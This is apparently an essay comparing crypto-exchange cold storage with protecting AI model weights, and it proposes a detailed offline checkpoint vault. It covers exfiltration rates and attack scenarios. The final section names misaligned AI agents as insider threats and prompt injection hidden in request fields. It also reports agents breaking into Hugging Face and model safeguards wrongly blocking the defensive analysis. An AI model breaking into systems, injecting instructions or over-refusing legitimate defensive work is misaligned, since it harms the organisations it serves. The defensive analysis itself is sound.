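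Those rates might still mislead. Exchanges that run vaults are probably more careful about everything else too, which would make cold storage look more effective than it is. They may also be larger and attract more skilled thieves, which would have the opposite effect.

Comparing wallets within one exchange avoids some of these problems. Upbit, for example, was keeping nearly all its customers' assets offline when thieves robbed one of its hot wallets in 2025. The hot and cold wallets had the same owner and faced the same thieves, and the reported loss came from the hot wallet. A few cases like this are better evidence than the industry totals, though they can't rule out that the thieves chose the easier target.

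Cold storage looks less effective when losses are measured by value. The Bybit theft alone, from a cold wallet, equaled about two thirds of TRM's $2.2 billion. Large thefts from cold wallets are to be expected if exchanges keep most of their money there. The record supports the claim that cold storage blocks a particular route of attack, but not any figure for how much safer it makes the owner.

### A checkpoint is the key, not the coin

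Model weights resemble a private key because both are secret numbers that give power to whoever has them. But the weights are also the valuable asset itself, so a thief who has the file can run the model without further permission from anyone.

A hardware wallet can use its key without revealing it, but staff release a checkpoint by copying the weights themselves onto another machine. The closest equivalent in cryptocurrency is scanning one of Mt. Gox's paper wallets into a server. A careful owner would then move any remaining coins to a new key, but a developer has no similar remedy, because the old weights still work after a replacement model is trained. Returning the disk to the vault can't undo any copying that happened while it was out.

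Encrypting the checkpoint only partly protects the weights, because a thief who copies them after decryption never needs the key again. With cryptocurrency, a thief who controls a signing system still needs a new signature for every transfer.

The equivalent of offline signing would be to run the model inside the vault and let only its answers out. This is feasible at small scale. With 192 gigabytes of memory per chip, a two-terabyte model fits on 11 chips, so two ordinary eight-chip servers could run it for a research team. A service with millions of users would need a vault the size of a data centre, with a connection to the outside.

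Another approach resembles threshold signatures. Several machines each hold part of the weights and calculate an answer together, without any of them seeing all the weights. The machines have to exchange data throughout the calculation, which makes it much slower than running the model normally.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a more drastic method from the company Taalas, which builds a model permanently into a chip's transistors. The chips produce about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, around ten times as many as ordinary AI chips. Stealing a model stored this way might mean stealing a chip, and the owner could notice the loss. But the manufacturer needs the weights as a file to design the chip, and a well-equipped laboratory might be able to read the weights back out of the silicon.

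### One hot copy exposes the whole model

An exchange limits its losses by keeping 98% of its coins offline, but a developer who puts 98 of 100 copies of a model in a vault gets no such limit, because a thief who steals either of the other two has the whole model.

A thief needs only one copy of the weights. Suppose a developer has ten copies on separate systems, and each has an independent 2% chance of theft in a year. The chance that somebody steals at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Moving five copies offline reduces it to about 10%, and moving nine reduces it to 2%, ignoring the small risk that remains for the offline copies. But if all ten copies are on one network and a single break-in would expose them all, moving nine offline makes no difference unless the developer moves the tenth as well.

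Finding that copy may be difficult. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that some weights are still on researchers' own hardware as well as in data centres. RAND warns about checkpoints left over from training and "temporary" copies that nobody deleted. In its examples from other industries, attackers got into Uber's user data through backups in a less secure environment, and a thief stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had records of 17.5 million people.

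The idea of a hot share works better across a developer's whole collection of models. If a developer has 200 checkpoints and keeps only the four it uses online, an intruder on the network can take four models instead of 200. Unlike bitcoins, though, models differ in value, and the four in use are probably the developer's best.

A thief who steals a finished model may have little need for a vaulted early checkpoint that never learned to refuse dangerous requests, even though that checkpoint seems especially worth hiding. Gekker and colleagues cite research showing that a thief can remove a finished model's safeguards with relatively few training examples and keep its full abilities.

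### Detection and recovery

Sky Mavis took six days to notice the Ronin theft, and Mt. Gox took more than two years to discover its losses, even though the public ledger recorded every coin that left. A developer whose weights have been copied has even less evidence of the theft, because an ordinary inventory will show every disk in place and every file matching its hash.

A developer has to look for signs that its weights were copied, such as unusual traffic, unexplained access or a broken seal on a disk. Gekker and colleagues list model theft among the incidents that existing response plans largely don't cover and for which there is no clear way to detect, attribute or remedy the harm. Nilsson reconstructed the Mt. Gox theft from public transactions, but outsiders can do little to help investigate stolen weights because they can't see who has read a file inside an AI company. If the developer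 made each copy slightly different, it might be able to identify the source of one that appeared online, but a state that stole weights for its own use would have no reason to publish them.

Stolen coins are also difficult to recover, but an exchange can still reimburse its customers, as Coincheck did, because other coins or their value in cash can replace the stolen ones. A developer whose weights are stolen still has the model but has lost exclusive control of it, which no payment can restore.

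This also changes who bears the harm from poor security. An exchange that refunds its customers bears most of the cost of a theft. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm a compromise could cause, and that competition discourages any one of them from investing heavily in security. A developer has a commercial reason to guard its newest model, but much less reason to spend money guarding a retired one, even if a criminal could still use it. The care that exchanges take with their vaults is therefore weak evidence that developers would take similar care without being required to.

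Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, proposes pilot facilities that could serve as "emergency" secure sites for models whose importance becomes clear only after training. Moving a model there would protect it from then on, but couldn't recover copies thieves had already made.

### What makes checkpoints easier to protect

According to Nevo, no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. An idle checkpoint only has to be defended, and it has some advantages over a wallet key.

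The most obvious difference is that model weights are far larger than a cryptocurrency key, so they would take much longer to leak from an offline computer. RAND cites a study of 17 malware families, all probably the work of states, that used USB devices to get into air-gapped networks over 15 years. Once inside, malware still has to get the data out. Researchers have sent data from isolated computers as ultrasound through their speakers and as radio waves from their internal cables. At an illustrative 1,000 bits a second, a 32-byte key would leak in about a quarter of a second and a two-terabyte checkpoint in about 500 years.

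RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak a whole model this way, but that a thief could steal the decryption key instead. One team used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside the room. A thief would still need the encrypted file, which is a good reason to store the key and the file separately. A model's size also doesn't stop an employee from walking out with it on a disk.

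Checkpoints also need to leave the vault less often than cryptocurrency does. An exchange has to refill its hot wallet whether or not anything seems wrong, because customers are waiting for their money. If it opens the vault every second day, and each opening has a one in 1,000 chance of ending in a fraudulent transfer, the risk over a year is about 17%. With four checkpoint releases a year at the same odds, it is 0.4%. But people make more mistakes with procedures they rarely practise, and some releases will be urgent. Gekker and colleagues mention that a company responding to an attack may have to return to an earlier checkpoint it knows is safe.

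Model weights can also be restricted to a few destinations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in the data centre where it was trained and perhaps a few others, so that inspectors could monitor every use. It warns that securing those sites against the most capable states could take many years. Confining the weights is much easier for a retired model than for one that many teams are still developing.

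A thief can use a stolen coin immediately but needs computing power to use a stolen model. This is an obstacle for a thief who wants to serve millions of customers, but not for one who wants to plan a few cyberattacks. Two servers could run a two-terabyte model for the thief, just as they could inside a vault.

Perhaps the greatest advantage of a weight vault over a cold wallet is that staff can catch a mistaken release before it becomes a loss. At Bybit, thieves emptied the wallet within three minutes of submitting the signed transaction. If approvers release the wrong checkpoint to a machine with no network connection, the developer still controls the weights. Staff can compare the checkpoint with the request and erase it if the two don't match. A time lock can give an exchange a similar chance to reconsider, but only until the transfer goes through.

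This depends on using the right machine and on that machine actually being isolated. Many secret government networks automatically test whether they can reach the internet by accident. One expert told RAND that such networks had unintended connections about 300 times a year.

### Other precedents

Like cryptocurrency, the internet's naming system, DNS, uses offline keys. DNS translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures help computers detect forged answers, and the chain of signatures leads back to a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, keeps this key in hardware security modules at two guarded sites in the United States.

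About four times a year, people hold a ceremony at one of the sites to use the key. At least three of seven designated volunteers must attend to unlock the module. The participants follow a published script and stream the event online. Before signing, they compare the hash of the request with one read aloud by a representative of the company that submitted it, the kind of independent check Bybit's signers lacked. Each ceremony produces enough signatures for about three months. When a safe's lock jammed in February 2020, the ceremony took place a few days late without disrupting the internet.

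ICANN's root key ceremonies are a better model than an exchange for how a checkpoint vault would be opened. They are rare and planned, witnesses attend, and no customers demand withdrawals. But they share the main weaknesses of the cryptocurrency comparison, because the module signs without releasing its key and ICANN was able to replace the root key in 2018. No theft of the root key is publicly known, although one system's record is weak evidence of how often such vaults fail.

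Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, have a worse record. RAND describes how an intruder used a reseller's account at Comodo in 2011 to issue false certificates. A breach at DigiNotar the same year exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. As at Binance, the intruders needed only to control a system that could get things signed. Browser makers could stop trusting DigiNotar's certificates, but no one can disable a stolen model.

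The history of copied media is closer to the problem of weights. Film studios encrypted DVDs with the Content Scramble System, and RAND notes that the accidental exposure of a decryption key made the system permanently useless. The studios had to put the means of decryption in every customer's player, but a developer with an offline vault doesn't have to distribute it. The DVD precedent applies more directly to plans for distributing encrypted weights to customers' hardware. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* compares that approach to digital rights management, the technology that restricts copying of films and music.

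Muffett, a security engineer, doubts that anyone can control weights for long. He calls published advice on securing them "great infosec policy" but "utterly useless in the real world" for something as big as a frontier model. He cites Unix, an operating system whose closely held source code eventually became a commodity. That happened largely because other programmers wrote free systems that did the same job, which no vault could have prevented. Other developers will likewise train models that match today's best, so a model's weights may need protection for only a few years. If the model could help someone build a weapon, those years of protection might give defenders time to prepare.

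## An offline checkpoint vault, step by step

A developer first has to decide which weights can go offline. Retired models, abandoned experiments, backups, and unreleased models that nobody is testing can all be moved. A model in training has to stay online because thousands of machines are still changing its weights, and so does a model that serves customers. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to disguise weights in the memory of AI chips, points out that companies serve models from rented chips and shared data centres in many places, and that the weights stay there unchanged across millions of requests. A popular model therefore has many hot copies, and each may last a long time.

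An offline backup of a deployed model protects the developer against losing the weights or having an intruder alter them, but it doesn't keep the model secret.

Deleting every copy of a checkpoint is cheaper and safer than keeping it in a vault if nobody will ever need it again, but developers often have reasons to keep old models. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of every model it releases to the public for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models and, more speculatively, the models' welfare. It did not say where it would store the weights.

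Retirement doesn't always take a model offline either. Claude Opus 3 retired on 5 January 2026 and was the first Anthropic model to go through the full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic made an exception and kept it available because it was popular, without promising the same for later models. Developers usually shut old models down because the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number. The models they shut down are the obvious candidates for a vault.

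### One checkpoint's path through the vault

No developer seems to have published a full procedure for a vault like this, so the one below is a new proposal. Most of its parts come from exchange custody, RAND's recommendations, the SL5 draft and Trail of Bits' wallet design. Nobody has built the full design or tested its security, and its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose a developer is retiring a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, so that the file takes up one terabyte.

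#### Encryption

The vault has a private key *k* and a public key *K* = *kG*, which use the same elliptic-curve arithmetic as a wallet's keys. Five people each hold a share of *k* on an offline device, and any three of them together can use *k*. They generated the shares separately, so nobody has ever had all of *k*.

The training cluster needs only *K*. A program there picks a random number *r*, computes the point *rK*, and hashes it to get a 256-bit key for the file. It encrypts the checkpoint with that file key, writes the point *R* = *rG* at the front of the encrypted file, and erases both *r* and the file key. Someone with *k* can recover the file key by hashing *kR*, because *k*(*rG*) and *r*(*kG*) are the same point. A thief who has only *R* and *K* can't do this with an ordinary computer. A future quantum computer might make it possible, so a vault meant to last for decades should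 add a newer scheme designed to resist quantum attacks.

Staff can therefore deposit a checkpoint without using any of the vault's secrets, much as an exchange can receive coins at a cold address.

The cluster then hashes the encrypted file. Two people sign a deposit record identifying the model the hash belongs to, because a hash can show that a file hasn't changed but not what is in it.

#### Storage

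Staff copy the encrypted file onto two disks and lock them in separate buildings, under custodians who hold no key shares. The key holders keep their devices elsewhere, so a thief would need both a disk and three key shares to read the file.

RAND warns that encryption alone won't stop someone with physical access, who can hide a camera or a keylogger and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the data. Attackers posing as night janitors once planted keyloggers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. The vault avoids much of this problem because nobody ever unlocks a disk inside it. The machines there can read and hash an encrypted file but can't decrypt it.

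Before deleting the originals from the cluster, the developer makes a trial release to an isolated machine and checks that the model still gives the same answers. It then deletes the originals and searches its network for other copies. RAND recommends regular searches like this, even at SL2, unless the developer can prevent stray copies altogether.

#### The release request

Six months later, a researcher wants to compare the old model with a new one. The request contains the hash of the encrypted file, the identity key of the machine that will receive it, the purpose, an expiry date, and a serial number that prevents the request from being used twice. The vault's devices accept no other kind of message, so an approver can't sign anything as open-ended as the instruction that gave attackers control of Bybit's wallet.

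Three of the five key holders must approve the request, and the researcher who made it can't be one of them. RAND's SL3 requires several people to approve each full copy of the weights, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, so one of the three should be at that level. RAND also recommends fixing the number of copies in advance and letting no more than 20 people make them.

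Each approver hashes the encrypted file on separate equipment, ideally from a different maker and with different software. At a gigabyte a second, this takes about 17 minutes. The approver compares the result with the deposit record, then phones the researcher to confirm the destination and the purpose. From those details the approver computes

*q* = hash(file hash, destination key, purpose, expiry, serial number)

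on the same equipment, and checks that the signing device shows the same *q*. The device also displays the request in words. It takes the name of the destination from its own stored register of permitted machines, which serves as the vault's allowlist.

#### The delay

After the third approval, the file stays where it is for 48 hours. The request appears on a list that the whole security team can read, and any member can cancel it.

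Ethereum's whole network enforces a time lock, but the vault has no such network. The key holders' devices can be programmed not to help decrypt a file until the 48 hours are up, but a thief who extracted three shares could load them onto a device without that rule. The custodians therefore also keep the disk locked away until the delay ends. To bypass the delay, a thief would need three shares and either a stolen disk or a dishonest custodian.

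Adding a machine to the register takes seven days and the approval of a separate group, as Trail of Bits recommends for changes to a wallet's rules. Otherwise a thief could change the rules first, as the attacker did at Drift.

#### Delivery to a verified machine

The receiving machine has to identify itself and its software by attestation, as in confidential computing, before anyone sends it anything. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to do this with keys the manufacturer builds in. The key holders' devices check the attestation, which includes a fresh public key, against the register.

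Two couriers take a copy of the encrypted disk to the machine. Each of the three key holders' devices multiplies *R* by its share of *k*, encrypts the result with the machine's fresh public key and sends it to the machine. The chip combines the three results, as in a threshold signature, to get *kR*. It then hashes *kR* to recover the file key and decrypts the checkpoint. Nobody handles the file key or the readable weights. The three results can't be used to decrypt any other checkpoint, because each checkpoint has its own *R*.

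Chips on sale today don't fully support this. Until better ones exist, the developer could use an arrangement from RAND's SL3, in which researchers work freely with the weights on a computer or network in a closed room, with no outside connections and no working USB ports. Guards make sure nobody brings a storage device in or takes one out. RAND would give no more than 50 people access, but everyone in the room would be within reach of readable weights.

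#### Counting copies

When the request expires, the machine erases the file key and the weights, and signs a statement that it has done so. Staff shred the couriers' disk, because three key holders could still decrypt what is on it.

The custodians keep a running count of copies. If there were *C*₀ copies at the start of the month, and staff made *M* new ones and confirmed *X* deletions, there should now be *C*₀ + *M* − *X*. In this example the vault starts with two disks. The release adds the couriers' disk and the copy in the machine, and staff later confirm that both are gone, so the count should return to two. If staff search the shelves and the network and find three, somebody made a copy without recording it or recorded a deletion that never happened, and if they find only one, a disk is missing.

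This check is much weaker than an exchange's reconciliation. It can catch careless employees and missing disks, but a thief won't leave a stolen copy where the developer will look. RAND suggests planting a fake copy of the weights on a server that employees have no reason to open, with an alarm that goes off if somebody does. That might catch an intruder exploring the network, although RAND says many experts think such traps don't work.

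### How long the weights take to leave

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Moving it over a connection of one megabit a second would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. At 100 megabits a second, it would take about 22 hours.

To resume training later, a developer commonly saves a 4-byte working copy and two 4-byte running averages for each weight, a total of 12 terabytes for a trillion weights.

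| What the thief takes | At 1 Mbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | Onto a drive that writes 1 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only (1 TB) | 93 days | 22 hours | 17 minutes |
| Weights and data to resume training (12 TB) | 3 years | 11 days | 3.3 hours |

Brown and colleagues found that compression shortens all of these times. A thief who only wants to run the model can also leave the extra training data behind, so the size of that data gives little protection. A developer that doesn't plan to resume training a retired model can discard that data before the deposit.

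Under RAND's SL4, hardware would cap everything that leaves a protected site at perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, this allows 50 gigabytes a year, or around 13 kilobits a second, so a thief would need 20 years to take the whole file. At SL3, RAND suggests letting approved researchers run their own code on the weights, with a limit of, say, 50 accounts and a monthly quota of one gigabyte of output for each. A thief who controlled all 50 accounts could take a terabyte in 20 months. Caps like these would suit the machine that receives a checkpoint released from the vault.

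They do not address the last column of the table. A terabyte fits on one portable drive, and an employee with access to readable weights could copy that much within an hour. For this reason, the vault's staff can reach only encrypted files.

### The exchange thefts, replayed

A developer would repeat Coincheck's failure if it designed a vault but never used it. The retired model would stay on the cluster, where an intruder with one administrator's password could copy it overnight. Encrypting the checkpoint, moving it offline and deleting the originals prevents this, because the cluster no longer has the file or any means of decrypting it. The intruder can still take every model that the developer is training or serving, as well as any copy of the retired model that the search missed. They may also have copied the weights before the deposit.

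Mt. Gox may have lost its reserve through refills. The nearest equivalent for a checkpoint vault is a research machine that an intruder controls. If staff released another old checkpoint to it each month, with the proper approvals, the intruder could copy each one, and after a year the developer would have lost 12 models. The monthly count of copies would not reveal the theft, because the machine erases its own copy on schedule. If the intruder has altered the software that the chip reports, the identity check fails and the key holders' devices send nothing. An intruder who exploits a bug in approved software would pass the check, but the cap on the machine's output would still limit the damage. With a cap of 5% a year, about 0.4% of each model could leak during a one-month stay, and RAND doubts that such a small fraction is useful.

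At Ronin, a single network gave the attacker five signatures out of nine. The vault would have a similar weakness if three key holders going on holiday plugged their devices into a server so that colleagues could approve requests for them, and nobody ever unplugged the devices. One break-in could then produce three approvals. Keeping the devices offline prevents this, and any arrangement for a stand-in should expire automatically. The thief would also have to get a disk from the custodians, who would hold it for two days so that the security team could cancel the request. None of this stops a thief who uses the company's chain of command. If three key holders report to the same manager, someone who takes over that manager's account may be able to talk all three into approving, so no more than two of the five key holders should report to any one manager.

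In an attack like the one on Bybit, a thief would alter the web page on which approvers read release requests. The page would show a test server called Eval-4, while the request sent to the signing devices named the thief's own machine. Each approver would already have calculated *q* from what the researcher said on the phone, using equipment that never loaded the page. The device would show a different *q*, so the approver would refuse to sign. Even if all three approvers overlooked the difference, their devices would reject a machine that isn't in the register. A more careful thief could name a registered machine that they had already broken into, leaving only the comparison of *q* and the delay to stop the release. The comparison would also fail if the thief had tampered with the researcher's computer so that the researcher unknowingly asked for the wrong machine. In both cases the weights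 would go to a machine that the developer owns and can inspect, whereas Bybit's coins went to addresses it didn't control.

The Binance hackers apparently got their withdrawals signed by submitting them to a system that signed automatically. An intruder with a researcher's account could also submit a release request to the vault, but no program there approves requests by itself. An approver phones the researcher, who will say they never asked for the file. A dishonest researcher with a believable purpose would get past that call, and the developer would then depend on the limits of the receiving machine.

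A flaw like Coldcard's would matter during encryption. If the cluster's random number generator supplied only 40 bits of real randomness, a thief with a stolen disk could find *r* by trial and error, without the key holders. The program should therefore combine random numbers from two makers' devices, so that *r* is unpredictable as long as one of them works. If someone discovers the flaw later, the developer can encrypt the checkpoint again with a better key, but this won't help if somebody has already copied the old disk.

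### What the vault costs

#### Slower research

A release takes about three days, including the two-day delay and most of a day for hashing, copying and travel. This is tolerable for a planned comparison, but not for a researcher who wants to test an idea the same afternoon. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including those that use popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, need full access to the weights. The vault could therefore hinder some of the research that is a reason for keeping old models.

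The wait is also a security problem, because if it frustrates researchers enough, some will keep private copies and the developer will end up with more hot copies than before. The developer could reduce the temptation by scheduling releases in batches and keeping the most popular old models in the isolated room.

Waiting 48 hours could be very expensive in an emergency, such as when someone sabotages the current model and the developer needs last week's version. But an emergency override would invite a trick that RAND describes, in which attackers disrupt a critical service and expect staff to bypass their own defences in the rush to repair it. It seems better to keep recent backups at the training site, under the same protection as the model in training, and to use the vault for checkpoints that nobody will need in a hurry.

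#### Frequent checkpoints

Large training runs save checkpoints too often for the vault to store them all. A 90-day run that saves a 12-terabyte checkpoint every hour produces about 26 petabytes, enough to fill more than a thousand 24-terabyte drives. If staff deposit one checkpoint a week and the cluster overwrites the rest, the vault receives 13 checkpoints, or 156 terabytes.

With weekly deposits, an attack that destroyed every copy on the cluster would erase up to a week's work, or 3.5 days' work on average. If the run costs $100 million over 90 days, that average loss is about $3.9 million. The developer can multiply that figure by the chance of such an attack and compare the result with the cost of more frequent deliveries.

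A one-way link, whose hardware lets data into the vault but not out, would make daily deposits easy. But malware could come in with the data, and a vault with an incoming connection is not strictly cold. This compromise may be acceptable for backups of a model that is on the cluster anyway. Retired models should stay on a separate system without the link.

#### Lost keys

Suppose each of the five key shares has an independent 2% chance of going missing in any year. The chance that fewer than three survive the first year is below 0.01%. But if nobody checks the shares for 20 years, each has a 33% chance of being gone, and the developer has a 21% chance of losing every checkpoint in the vault. If the key holders test their shares every year and replace any that are missing, the risk of losing the checkpoints over the 20 years falls below 0.2%.

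A company that has promised to keep its models for as long as it exists needs the yearly test. The key holders can decrypt a small dummy file encrypted with *K*, which proves that the shares work without exposing a real checkpoint. The custodians should also read every disk in full and compare the hashes, because disks fail too, and they can do this without decrypting anything.

Raising the threshold from three to four would make theft about 40 times less likely and loss about 50 times more likely, under the assumptions used earlier to compare wallet rules. An exchange would probably refuse that trade-off, but it looks more attractive for an old model that could help someone build a weapon, because a theft could hurt many other people while a loss would mostly hurt the developer.

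### When AI agents write the software or file the requests

Thiergart and colleagues are preparing for laboratories whose models write and run their own research experiments, and they count a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, as an insider threat. Their draft has no measures specific to that threat yet, but it allows only tested and signed code inside the enclaves and keeps AI-written experiments outside. The vault's hashing and signing programs need at least the same testing and signing. Reviewers may use AI tools to check this code, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that code can be written to deceive such tools. If the same model wrote all of the approvers' separate hashing programs, the programs might also share a mistake. AI agents could submit more requests in a day than researchers do in a year, until tired approvers stop reading them, and the purpose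 field could contain hidden instructions for any AI system that screens the requests. The vault should therefore accept only a few requests a month, make a named employee answerable for each one, and never give an agent a key share. Its staff may also need their own AI model for investigating incidents. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack, mistaking them for an attack in progress. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models, which it could run itself.
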